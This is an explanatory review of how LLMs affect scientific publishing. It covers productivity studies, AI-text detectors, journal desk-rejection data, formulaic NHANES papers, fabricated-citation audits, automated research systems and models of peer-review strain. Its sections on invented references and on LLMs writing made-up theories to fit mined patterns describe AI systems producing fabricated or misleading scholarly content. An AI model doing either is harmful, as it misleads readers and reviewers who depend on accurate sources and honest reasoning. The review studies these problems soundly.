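In their August 2026 reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues accept that the effect is real but say it is too small to explain their result. Their detector flagged 14.7% of papers at a loose threshold and 5.4% at a strict one, and it showed a larger gain than random flags at those same rates. They add that random flags tend to pick out productive authors, who are more likely to be LLM users, so some of the gain from random flags may be a real effect of AI.

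They then tried four comparisons that avoid the quiet-month problem:

- **Separate years.** They identified LLM users from papers posted in 2023, then compared those authors' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. This comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed between those years could affect it.
- **Stricter control group.** They compared newly flagged authors with others who had submitted the same number of papers that month and had no flag so far. Some of the others would start using LLMs later, which makes the estimate too low if LLMs do raise output.
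- **Lagged use.** They checked whether authors whose papers looked more LLM-written in one quarter submitted more in the next. They did, but the result isn't a percentage that one can compare with the others.
- **Most and least LLM-like.** They flagged the 0.2% of papers that looked most LLM-written, then the 0.2% that looked least so, and compared the gains.

| Comparison | Extra output | Same test before ChatGPT |
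|---|---|---|
| Original event study, arXiv | 36% | about 12%, in Renault and colleagues' version |
| Detector minus random flags at the same rate | 13% to 20% | – |
| Separate years | 17% to 25% | −1% to 0% |
| Stricter control group | 7% | about zero |
| Most minus least LLM-like papers | 15% | zero or negative |

The reply makes a good case that LLM users did submit more papers, but its estimates are well below 36%. The bioRxiv and SSRN figures use the same dating rule, so they are probably too high as well. Kusumegi and colleagues say they claim only a positive association, not one of a particular size, and they don't claim that LLMs caused it. A researcher with several papers to finish has more reason than usual to try an LLM, which could explain some of the association.

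Even if every author's output had risen by the original 36% since September 2024, that would explain only a little over half of the 63% by which arXiv's September 2026 total exceeded the old trend, and many authors were already using LLMs in 2024. The rest presumably comes from better tools, new authors and the boom in papers about AI. Models that can write code and run analyses could raise output much more than GPT-3.5 did, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect later effects to be far larger than the ones they measured. AI also fits the timing better than the older causes, since the number of scientists doesn't grow by a third in a year.

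### What AI-text detectors can show

AI-text detectors estimate how much of a text an LLM wrote. They work best on large collections, where researchers can compare the share of flagged papers before and after ChatGPT. They're weak evidence about a single paper. The share that Kusumegi and colleagues flagged varied almost threefold depending on the detection threshold alone.

False alarms are common enough to matter. Renault and colleagues' detector produced a gain of about 12% on papers from before ChatGPT, while randomly flagging 10% of papers produced a gain of about 17%, so the detector was probably flagging roughly 7% of abstracts that no chatbot had touched. The detector was a reconstruction, and the original may do better.

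Detectors also miss a lot of AI use. Kusumegi and colleagues say theirs almost certainly fails when authors heavily edit an LLM's text, and it can't identify which co-author used one. It is based on GPT-3.5's vocabulary, so it may miss text from later models that use different words. It checks only abstracts, so it gives no direct information about AI use in proofs, code or data analysis. Prachee Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's new limit, describes researchers whose AI agents run analyses overnight and who get from one question to the next in days. If they write their own abstracts, a detector that checks only abstracts will count them as not using AI.

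Detectors may well flag a paper by a scientist who spent three years on an experiment and had an LLM correct the English. They can't distinguish it from a paper that an LLM wrote from start to finish. Both raise the count of flagged papers, but in the first case AI may only have helped a slow writer publish research that already existed.

### How rarely authors say they used AI

Authors could settle much of this by saying what they used AI for, but they almost never do. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) reports an analysis in the journal PNAS of 75,172 papers published since 2023, of which only about 0.1% (roughly 75) explicitly disclosed AI use. Even at the strict threshold, Kusumegi and colleagues' detector flagged a share of arXiv papers about 50 times as large. The two collections differ and some flags are false alarms, but neither is likely to explain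 so large a gap.

Some authors presumably hide their use of AI, and others may think that using it to correct their English doesn't count. Dahl says there is no agreed line between acceptable help and misuse. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it. According to Blake, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, made undisclosed use grounds for retraction in August 2025. Authors therefore have a reason to disclose AI use when they submit, but those who didn't now have a reason not to admit it.

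## Are the additional papers worse?

Many of the additional papers are worse. Editors at one management journal rejected submissions written mostly by AI far more often than other submissions, and near-identical studies based on public health datasets have multiplied. It is less clear how much of this is due to AI, since people with little to report also have the most reason to use AI to write their papers.

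Bad papers do different kinds of harm. A false paper draws a wrong conclusion, perhaps in good faith, and other people may act on it. A fabricated paper contains data or sources that a person or a program made up. A redundant paper repeats a published study, which wastes reviewers' time and makes the finding look better supported than it is. An unimportant paper is correct and new, but hardly anyone needs it. Readers can ignore it once it is in print, so it mostly burdens editors and reviewers. One paper can have several of these faults, and a method that counts one fault usually misses the others.

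### A journal that scored its own submissions

The fullest evidence comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), all editors at the journal, ran the abstracts of 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 through Pangram, an AI-text detector that scores text from 0% (human) to 100% (AI). They also scored 230 full manuscripts and found that the abstract's score was a fair guide to the full manuscript's on average, but not for any single paper.

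Submissions rose by 42% from the period January 2022 to November 2023 to the period January 2024 to November 2025. The editors describe the first period as before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so 12 of that period's 23 months came after the release. If submissions were already climbing in 2023, they have grown by more than 42% since ChatGPT.

The editors attribute nearly all the growth to AI, because the number of abstracts scoring under 15% fell while every other band grew. Some of that shift is only a change of habit, since an author who would have submitted anyway may now draft with AI and land in a higher band. The editors' decisions since ChatGPT's release differ a lot between bands:

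| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI did authors no harm. Above 30% the desk-rejection rate was 62%, against 43% below it. (Gartenberg and colleagues put the gap at nearly 30 points, but their own counts give 19.)

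The 3.2% is probably a little too low. Of the 144 papers in the top band that went to reviewers, the journal rejected 83 and invited 15 to revise. The other 46 had neither outcome, presumably because the reviews weren't finished. Only 6% of the reviewed papers in the lowest band had neither outcome. If the undecided papers fare like the decided ones, the share invited to revise will be about 4.7% for the top band and 12.7% for the lowest, which is still a wide gap.

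Papers scoring over 70% made up 10% of submissions but only about 6% of those sent out for review. Editors rejected most of them before that stage and so did most of the work, and the journal has increased its number of deputy editors from six to eleven.

We can't tell from a desk rejection whether a paper was false, dull, badly argued or unsuitable for the journal. Poor prose doesn't fully explain the rejections, because the AI score still predicted rejection when Gartenberg and colleagues allowed for readability. In that model, a paper with an AI score of 100% was 27 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than one with a score of 0%. The difference fell to 19 points when they also took account of which editor handled the paper and whether all its authors worked outside the main English-speaking countries. Papers from such teams had a desk-rejection rate 32 points higher whatever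 their AI score, and using AI did not reduce it.

The link between AI use and rejection was no longer significant when the editors compared papers by the same author. This suggests that people who use AI heavily would have had more papers rejected anyway. The comparison only uses authors who submitted several papers with different AI scores, so it could miss a modest effect. The editors report this result in a footnote and add that whether AI or the author is the cause makes little difference to the journal, which receives too many of these papers either way.

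*In defense of more and better AI* (Thiel, 2026) suggests that the finding in the footnote could have been the main one. If AI use isn't itself the problem, rules that discourage it may be misdirected. Thiel also objects to the main measure of writing quality, the Flesch reading-ease score, which fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. A scholar trained in German philosophy might make an excellent argument in long sentences full of long words, use AI to put it into English, and score badly. This is a good reason to distrust the readability figures, and it may apply to editors' tastes as well, although editors and reviewers did read the papers rather than apply a formula.

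Another defence of AI-assisted research, Times Higher Education's *In the AI era, the human struggle*, argues that how an author produced a contribution doesn't affect its value if it is sound, rigorous and accurately cited. That seems right about any one paper, but somebody has to find out whether the paper is sound. In the same article, Thiel describes having to review a largely AI-generated manuscript that plagiarised earlier work.

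Gartenberg and colleagues also looked for an effect of career pressure. Many business schools reward publication in a list of 24 journals, including *Organization Science*, that the University of Texas at Dallas has used to rank schools since 2005. The editors identified 48 schools whose output in those journals rose sharply after the ranking appeared and matched each with a school that had published about as much before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, annual submissions rose by about 1.2 more per school in the first group than in the second. All of the difference came from abstracts scoring above 15% for AI text. But about 60% of it was in the 15% to 30% band, whose papers did as well with editors as human-written ones, and only 14% was in the top band, so most of the additional papers from schools that respond to rankings aren't the bad ones.

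The editors found 1.9% of their rejected top-band papers published in other journals, compared with 0.8% of rejected papers scoring under 15%. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal.

### The same survey, over and over

A template paper applies one fixed recipe to a public dataset with the variables changed. The best-documented examples use the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews, examines and takes samples from about 10,000 people every two years and puts the results online for anyone to download. Matt Spick's group at the University of Surrey has studied them closely. In Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, the recipe goes roughly like this:

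1. Pick a predictor $x$, such as vitamin D in the blood, and a condition, such as depression.
2. Fit a model of the probability $P$ that a person has the condition, adding standard background variables: $$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1x+\beta_2\,\text{age}+\beta_3\,\text{sex}+\dots$$
3. Report $e^{\beta_1}$, the factor by which the odds of the condition change for each unit of $x$, if its p-value is below 0.05.
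4. Change $x$ or the condition and start again.

Free software packages already handle the download and much of the analysis, and an LLM can write the text. Suchak and colleagues found 341 such papers in 147 journals. There were on average four a year from 2014 to 2021, and the number then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The 2022 jump came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Paper mills and convenient software are likelier causes, and LLMs probably sped up a business that was already growing. Of the 316 papers from 2021 onwards, 292 had a main author based in China. *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, a later paper from the same group (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues) on another American database, examines how paper mills serve other markets.

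The main statistical fault is that each paper reports one test as if nobody had run any others. The 341 papers cover 169 predictors and 138 conditions, which makes about 23,300 possible pairs. Even if no predictor were related to any condition, about 1,170 of those pairs would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance.

Suchak and colleagues took the 28 papers that each linked something to depression and treated them as one study with 28 tests. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which puts the $m$ p-values in order and multiplies the $i$-th smallest by

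$$\frac{m}{i}\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m\Big).$$

For 28 tests, the bracket equals 3.93. The paper on vitamin D had a p-value of 0.032, the 23rd smallest, so its adjusted p-value is $0.032\times\tfrac{28}{23}\times3.93\approx0.15$. Only 13 of the 28 findings stayed below 0.05 after adjustment.

That result depends on a strict correction. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg version leaves out the bracket, and all 28 findings would pass it. But both versions count only published tests. If the 28 were the successes from a search through all 169 predictors, the common version would also leave only 13. Nobody knows how many failed tests went unpublished, so 13 is a reasonable guess rather than a count of true findings.

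Authors also tended to use only some of the survey years without explaining why. Of 14 papers on one blood marker of inflammation, ten left out years that were available. Two of them linked the marker to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, though the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. A researcher who can choose the years has many more chances to find a p-value below 0.05.

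It is easier to prove that a paper is redundant than that it is false. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (2025), Maupin, Suchak and colleagues searched for NHANES papers that studied the same predictor and the same condition in the same population, apart from small changes in years or age range. They found 411 such papers, covering 156 pairings of predictor and condition. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year paired the same diet-and-lifestyle score with chronic kidney disease. Journals often published the same pairing more than once, and *Frontiers in Nutrition* did so 29 times.

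To see how easy this is, the group had LLMs rewrite three published papers with altered numbers, which took about two hours per paper. The plagiarism checker iThenticate gave the rewrites overall similarity scores of 26%, 19% and 14%, with no more than 5% from any single source, so none would normally have been flagged.

Redundant papers can mislead people who try to weigh the evidence fairly. If a literature reviewer pools six analyses of the same survey participants as six independent studies, the margin of error shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of six) with no new information. In one real case, a careful NHANES analysis found that the link between vitamin D and depression disappears after allowing for diet quality and whether people can afford enough food. Maupin and colleagues found three simpler papers that report the link, and counted 30 citations to those and two to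 the careful one.

NHANES may just be where the problem is easiest to see. Spick's group later used trends from before 2023 to forecast how many papers would use each of 36 large health datasets, then compared the forecasts with the actual numbers. According to *AI-Assisted Paper Mills Are Flooding Health Research Databases* (GRADE Working Group, 2026), nine datasets stood out as likely targets, including NHANES and UK Biobank. A sudden rise in papers could also mean that more scientists had found a good dataset, so the forecasts can help identify suspect datasets but can't show that the papers are bad. Similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals (Byrne and Stender, 2025, *More science friction for less science fiction*), and two big publishers now refuse studies that use NHANES alone.

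### References to papers that don't exist

LLMs sometimes make up sources, with a plausible title, the names of real researchers and a suitable journal. Made-up sources are unusually easy to count, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, but audits have produced widely different estimates of how common they are.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, discarded websites and other non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the titles still unmatched. Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure journals, so they counted only the excess over the failure rate before LLMs. By August 2025, this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical journal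 articles) and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend held to the end of the year, those four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, used a stricter method on PubMed Central alone. They took the 97 million references that carried a PubMed number, looked up the paper each number belongs to, and compared titles. Software and then an LLM filtered out mismatches caused by formatting, and a search of four databases checked whether the remaining cited titles existed. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three people checked a sample of 500 and found the system right 91% of the time. Topaz and colleagues didn't measure how many invented references the system missed.

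The two audits give very different rates for PubMed Central. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so the audit's rate means roughly 14 invented references per 100 papers. Topaz and colleagues' rate for the end of 2025 is about half of one per 100 papers, some 27 times lower. An invented reference is less likely than a real one to carry a PubMed number, so Topaz and colleagues probably miss most of them. Zhao and colleagues' rate also includes the effect of anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two, but both audits show a steep rise.

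An audit can also go badly wrong. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. A reader's question prompted him to recheck the figure, and he withdrew it in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). His program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces made it join valid identifiers to the text after them, and it had found no references in 16 of the papers. Using the papers' source files and checking doubtful cases by hand, he found 13 invented references out of 9,012, or 0.14%.

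Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeras, mixtures of real and invented details. One gave the correct arXiv identifier for a well-known paper on getting LLMs to improve their own answers, but with invented authors and extra words in the title. A program that only checks whether the identifier works would have approved it. Ready-made checking tools can also flag good references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had faults. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good references.

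Peer reviewers don't catch most invented references either. Three to five experts reviewed each paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The detection company GPTZero then scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers, and its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites another audit, which found that about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and a security conference combined had two or more references that were probably invented. Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

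Invented references also appear in smaller fields. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at the field's main conference rose from three to 17 in a year. Across the whole collection they studied, the researchers found 464 suspicious references but could confirm only 30 as invented.

A paper with an invented reference can still have a correct result, because someone who ran a careful experiment may have let an LLM fill in a background paragraph. But no author opened that source, and invented references tend to go with other weaknesses. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at about 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, and by 2025 they had caught up. Invented references are usually a small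 part of a reference list. Seven of İlter's 13 came from a single survey, but that survey cites 336 works. Zhao and colleagues also point out that citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't make is more common and harder to detect.

### Papers that software writes from start to finish

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) show how much of a finance paper can be produced from a template. They had a program search company accounts for possible predictors of share prices. Of more than 30,000 candidates, 95 passed a demanding series of tests. LLMs then wrote several complete papers about each one, giving each paper a different theory to explain the same pattern and citations to support it.

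Since only 95 of 30,000 candidates got through, many of those patterns may be real features of past prices, but the explanations for them are unreliable. A reader of one of the papers would think that the data had confirmed an existing theory, when the LLM had written the theory to fit the pattern and could have argued for another. Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that AI could "industrialize" this practice, known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) recommends putting more weight on tests with new data, which a theory written to fit old data has no special reason to pass.

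In machine learning, software can run the experiments too. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, takes a project from idea to finished paper and then reviews the paper. Its developers put the cost of a paper from the first version, in 2024, at under $15. In a later test, they submitted three generated papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference, with the organisers' consent. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that one scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, though workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference. The developers also found that papers improved with more computing power and better underlying models, but they used their own automated reviewer to score them.

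The newest systems still depend on people at important points. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists what each system is given and who checks its work. One system spent six days on a manuscript in computational physics, but people chose the field, selected the background knowledge and set up the review stages. *The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026) describes a paper on training neural networks that reviewers accepted for a talk at the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026. The team submitted only that paper, after checking it thoroughly and editing it, so the reviewers were judging the people's work as well as the system's.

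ScientistTwo, also from 2026, covers more of the research process than most systems, including simulated reviews and the authors' replies to them. But it takes its problems, datasets and measures of success from published papers. This will most likely produce correct papers that score slightly better on somebody else's question. The system relies mostly on other AI models to judge whether such papers are worth a reviewer's time, and people score only some of the output.

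## What happens to peer review when submissions outgrow reviewers?

Editors invite more people for each review, wait longer for answers and reject papers that no reviewer has read. Their decisions also become more random. These problems began years before LLMs, and two recent mathematical models describe how they could get worse as papers take less work to produce. Some of the models' assumptions are well supported, but others have no evidence yet.

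### Nine invitations for two reviews

Researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to eight years of records from Silverchair's ScholarOne system, reported in NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). An editor who needs two reviewers therefore has to invite about nine people, up from about five. For every 100 invitations, Silverchair says, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer. At that rate, nine invitations mean about 37 days of waiting, though editors can shorten this by inviting several people at once.

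In the same data, the pool of reviewers grew by 54% while the number of invitations slightly more than doubled. Reviewers now accept invitations at about half the earlier rate, so ScholarOne's journals seem to get roughly as many reviews as in 2018, from a larger pool. Silverchair also reports that desk rejections have risen along with submissions, which is one way to handle more papers with the same amount of reviewing.

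Reviewers were becoming harder to recruit long before ChatGPT. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals, where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals* (Midway, Hendee and Daugherty) examined 6,606 manuscripts from 2011 to 2021 and found that editors had to send significantly more invitations. *Editor Fatigue* (Franceschet, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 researchers were accepting fewer than half of the invitations from many political science journals. Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025) shows that in ScholarOne's data the shift began in 2020 and grew every year.

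Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, suggest several older reasons why academics are less willing to review. Reviewers used to get an early look at unpublished work, a perk that preprints have taken away. An emailed invitation shows less interest in someone's opinion than a mailed manuscript with a handwritten note did, and people feel less guilty about ignoring it. More academics are also on short contracts that leave little room for unpaid work.

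Editors may also be asking the wrong people. Reviewers in South Asia increased their output by 93% between 2018 and 2024, while those in North America reduced theirs by 5.7%. NISO notes that researchers in East and Southeast Asia are more likely to accept review invitations than those in the US, the UK and Western Europe. Silverchair found that editors rely most on the least effective ways of finding reviewers, and that the most effective is already knowing the person.

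Peer review hasn't collapsed. In 2024 the time from submission to acceptance fell more than in any other year since 2018, and Silverchair concluded in 2026 that peer review is "still working: unevenly, inefficiently, under accumulating strain, but working". Silverchair sells peer review software to journals, so it has a reason to sound reassuring. Its figures on acceptance times also stop in 2024, before the steepest growth in submissions.

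In late 2026, a journal rejected a paper by computational biologist Stephen Turner and colleagues without review. The paper was about how bioinformaticians package their software. Turner (2026) reproduces the rejection letter in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*. The journal's reason was unrelated to the paper itself: it cited a "dramatic increase" in submissions and said its reviewing capacity had not kept pace. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in the previous six months and was turning down more requests than ever. This is only one letter, from an unnamed journal.

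### Why cheaper submission brings in weaker papers

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, and Kevin Gross, a statistician, start from the fact that authors choose where to send their work. In their model, a selective journal has room for a fixed share $k$ of a field's manuscripts. Each author has a rough idea of how good their manuscript is, and a reviewer gives it a score equal to its true quality plus a random error. The journal publishes everything above a cut-off score, chosen to fill its space exactly.

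Submitting costs the author $c$, which includes the delay in publishing elsewhere if the journal says no. Publishing in the journal is worth $v$. Rank authors from 0 to 1 by how good they think their own paper is, and let $a(q)$ be the chance of acceptance for the author at rank $q$. That author submits if $v\,a(q)$ is greater than $c$. The chance rises with rank, so there is a weakest submitter, at rank $\hat q$, for whom submitting is only just worthwhile. Two conditions fix the outcome:

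$$a(\hat q)=\frac{c}{v},\qquad \int_{\hat q}^{1}a(q)\,dq=k .$$

If publication is worth five times the cost of submitting, a paper is worth submitting when it has at least a 1 in 5 chance of acceptance. If the cost halves, a 1 in 10 chance is enough, so people submit more papers. The journal has no more space than before, so it raises its cut-off, and good papers become less likely to be accepted too.

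How many more papers arrive depends on how well authors and reviewers judge quality. Suppose the journal has room for 20% of manuscripts, and the typical error of both authors and reviewers is as large as the typical difference in quality between papers. Bergstrom and Gross use these values in one of their illustrations. Solving the two conditions numerically gives:

| Situation | Manuscripts submitted | Share of submissions accepted |
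|---|---|---|
| Reward five times the cost | 55% | 37% |
| Cost halved | 74% | 27% |
| Cost halved, and variance of reviewers' errors doubled | 82% | 24% |

Halving the cost brings in about a third more submissions, but the journal publishes the same number of papers. The last row shows the effect of noisy reviewing. When scores depend more on luck, a weak paper has a better chance relative to a strong one, so more people with weak papers submit.

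More submissions force editors either to ask their best reviewers to do more or to use less suitable ones. Reviews become less accurate, which attracts still more submissions. In the model, this loop settles at a new balance, with more submissions and noisier reviews than the original change alone would have caused. The loop also makes a temporary shock last longer. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this as one reason reviewers' habits didn't return to normal after the pandemic, which would fit the turn in ScholarOne's data in 2020.

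When several journals are equally selective, rejected authors can try another one. They have good reason to, because reviews are noisy and a rejection is weak evidence of a paper's quality. In the extreme case, where authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many journals as they like, only the best 20% of manuscripts are submitted and all of them are eventually published. Review then only discourages everyone else from submitting. The weakest of the submitted papers needs five attempts on average, each with new reviewers, if its chance of acceptance is 1 in 5 each time, and ten if the cost of each attempt halves.

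Desk rejection helps when an editor can judge a paper reasonably well from a quick read, as *Organization Science*'s editors seem to do with submissions that AI mostly wrote. It improves the papers a journal publishes and spares reviewers. But journals draw on the same reviewers, so a journal that sends out a doubtful paper gets all the benefit of the reviews, while every journal shares the burden on reviewers. Bergstrom and Gross conclude that journals will desk-reject less than they should. A rejection like Turner's lacks the usual benefit, because a journal that turns papers away for lack of reviewers hasn't sorted the good from the bad. The authors will probably send the paper to another journal, whose editor will have to find reviewers.

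The model isn't about AI, and its cost $c$ is the cost of submitting a paper, not of writing it. An LLM can reformat a manuscript for another journal or draft a cover letter in minutes, but it can't shorten the months an author loses waiting for a rejection. If most of the cost is waiting, AI won't halve it. On the other hand, each author in the model has one manuscript of fixed quality, so the model leaves out the most obvious effect of AI, that people write more papers, as well as authors who polish a paper less because they expect reviewers to ask for changes anyway.

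### Have reviews become noisier?

ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, so researchers can check part of this loop. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) covers the first round of reviews for each conference from ICLR 2023 to ICLR 2027, a period in which the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. By early November 2026, reviewers had written 125,048 reviews for ICLR 2027. If each took three hours, that is about 188 years of full-time work.

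They measure noise as a ratio $r$, the variance of reviewers' errors divided by the variance of quality among papers. Two reviews of the same paper then have a correlation of $1/(1+r)$. The ratio rose from 2.73 to 4.21, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19. They also simulated a conference with each year's noise, number of reviews and rating scale. In the simulation, a paper in the top tenth had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and a 25% chance in 2027.

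This looks like the loop that Bergstrom and Gross describe, but the details differ. ICLR used the same rating scale from 2023 to 2025, and reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less at the end than at the start. But the papers became harder to tell apart. The estimated variance between papers fell by a third, and ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total. Perhaps more of the submissions were middling, or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8, but we can't tell which from the scores.

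The conference selected papers less accurately in 2027, mostly because of how it rationed reviewing. Papers had received an average of 3.09 reviews by early November, compared with about four in earlier years, and reviewers had four ratings to choose from instead of six. In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points from 2026 to 2027. Fewer reviews per paper caused about half of that drop, the coarser rating scale caused most of the rest, and greater noise caused only 0.7 points.

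In these results, "quality" means whatever a paper's reviewers tend to agree on, which could be a shared mistake. The simulation also uses only first-round scores, while ICLR makes its decisions after authors have replied and reviewers have discussed the paper.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that reviewers' own confidence also fell slightly between ICLR 2017 and ICLR 2026, from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. But most of the fall had happened by ICLR 2023, whose reviewers wrote their reports just before ChatGPT came out.

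So a heavier load can make decisions less accurate even if no individual reviewer gets worse. There is no direct evidence for the other half of the loop, in which authors notice the randomness and submit more because of it. Arbuzov and colleagues say they believe it but can't show it. Testing it would require tracking where rejected and withdrawn papers are submitted next. There are many to track, since authors withdrew 25% of the papers reviewed for ICLR 2025, up from 21% two years earlier.

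### When effort stops revealing quality

Peter Achim of the University of York reaches a gloomy result in *The Verification Bottleneck* even without an increase in submissions. In his model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor doesn't and can see only a paper's scope, meaning how much it attempts, such as how many cases it covers or experiments it includes. Scope takes work to produce and reviewers' time to check.

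The editor decides how thorough a review to give to papers of each scope, and tries to get as much verified knowledge as possible from the hours that reviewers offer. Verified knowledge here means the scientific value that reviewing can be expected to establish. Strong researchers are more willing to take on a large project, so the editor can use scope to sort them from weak ones. This works only if weak researchers don't find it worthwhile to imitate strong ones. For a weak researcher, this condition must hold:

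$$v_{\text{large}}-v_{\text{small}}\;\le\;c_{\text{large}}-c_{\text{small}},$$

where $v$ is the value of having the large or small paper reviewed and $c$ is the cost of producing it.

Suppose the gain on the left is 10 and the extra work on the right is 12. The weak researcher writes the small paper. If AI halves the extra work to 6, imitation becomes worthwhile. The editor can demand larger papers until imitation again takes more work than it is worth, but reviewers then have to check all the additional material. Or the editor can treat the two kinds of paper more alike until the gain from imitating is no more than 6, which means spending more review time on weak work and less on strong work. Achim proves that as papers take less work to produce, keeping the gain from imitation at any fixed size eventually requires more reviewing hours than any finite supply can provide.

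His main theorem is that there is a level of technology beyond which further progress never increases verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor always follows the best possible policy. Reviewers make the loss larger, because they offer fewer hours when an average hour of reviewing contributes less to science. In a simple case where the total cost of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, their withdrawal multiplies the loss by

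$$\frac{2}{2-\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which verified knowledge rises when reviewing time rises by 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a 3% loss becomes a 4% loss. The decline can level off once the editor gives every paper the same treatment, but under some further conditions it continues.

The result reverses if the editor can see quality directly. Nobody can then gain by imitating stronger researchers, so making papers easier to produce doesn't reduce verified knowledge or reviewing time. This is probably the model's most useful lesson, because some results are already close to this case. Anyone could check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture within minutes, however much work the announcement appeared to contain. Such a check shows whether a result is correct, but not whether it is valuable.

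Achim proves that the threshold exists but doesn't say where it is, so the model doesn't show whether biology or economics has passed it. Even if verified knowledge falls, society may not be worse off, because researchers also spend less time and money producing papers, and those savings could outweigh the loss.

### Which assumptions have evidence behind them?

| Assumption | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
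| A heavier load makes reviewing less accurate | Bergstrom and Gross | Partial. ICLR's scores became a poorer guide, but individual reviewers were no more erratic up to 2025 |
| Authors submit more when decisions are more random | Bergstrom and Gross | None directly. It follows from authors weighing their chances |
| AI makes submitting cheaper | Needed to apply Bergstrom and Gross to AI | Indirect. AI saves writing time, but not the wait for a decision |
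| Effort no longer reveals quality | Achim | Good for complex prose, which Kusumegi and colleagues found had become a bad sign in LLM-assisted papers. Nobody has tested scope itself |
| Reviewers volunteer according to the scientific value of the work | Achim | Some. Reviewers give a paper's likely contribution as a leading reason for accepting. Nobody has shown that they withdraw as average quality falls |
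| Checking a paper costs reviewers as much as before | Achim | Doubtful. Over half of reviewers already use AI for some reviewing tasks |

The recruitment figures don't prove either model. The fall in accepted review invitations from 43% to 22% fits Achim's account of discouraged reviewers, but it fits busy people with full inboxes equally well, and much of it came before easily produced papers could have discouraged anyone. The last assumption matters most for the future. If AI reduces the effort of checking papers as fast as it reduces the effort of writing them, Achim's result no longer follows. How well AI can check papers is a separate question.

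### Don't more authors mean more reviewers?

If submissions rise because more people are doing research, the number of possible reviewers rises too, since authors can review. The load on each reviewer needn't change.

The best example is the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to Verma, it received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, from 75,000 authors. The committee that oversees reviewing tripled to 28,000 people. So the number of papers per committee member fell by about a third while submissions doubled. The programme chairs, Jenkins and Taylor (2026), in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, write that each of nearly 26,000 papers got at least two human reviews, and papers that reached a second phase got at least three. Two reviews of 26,000 papers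 is 52,000 reviews, or fewer than two per committee member before the second phase. (Verma gives 22,977 reviewed papers, probably because the chairs also count special tracks.)

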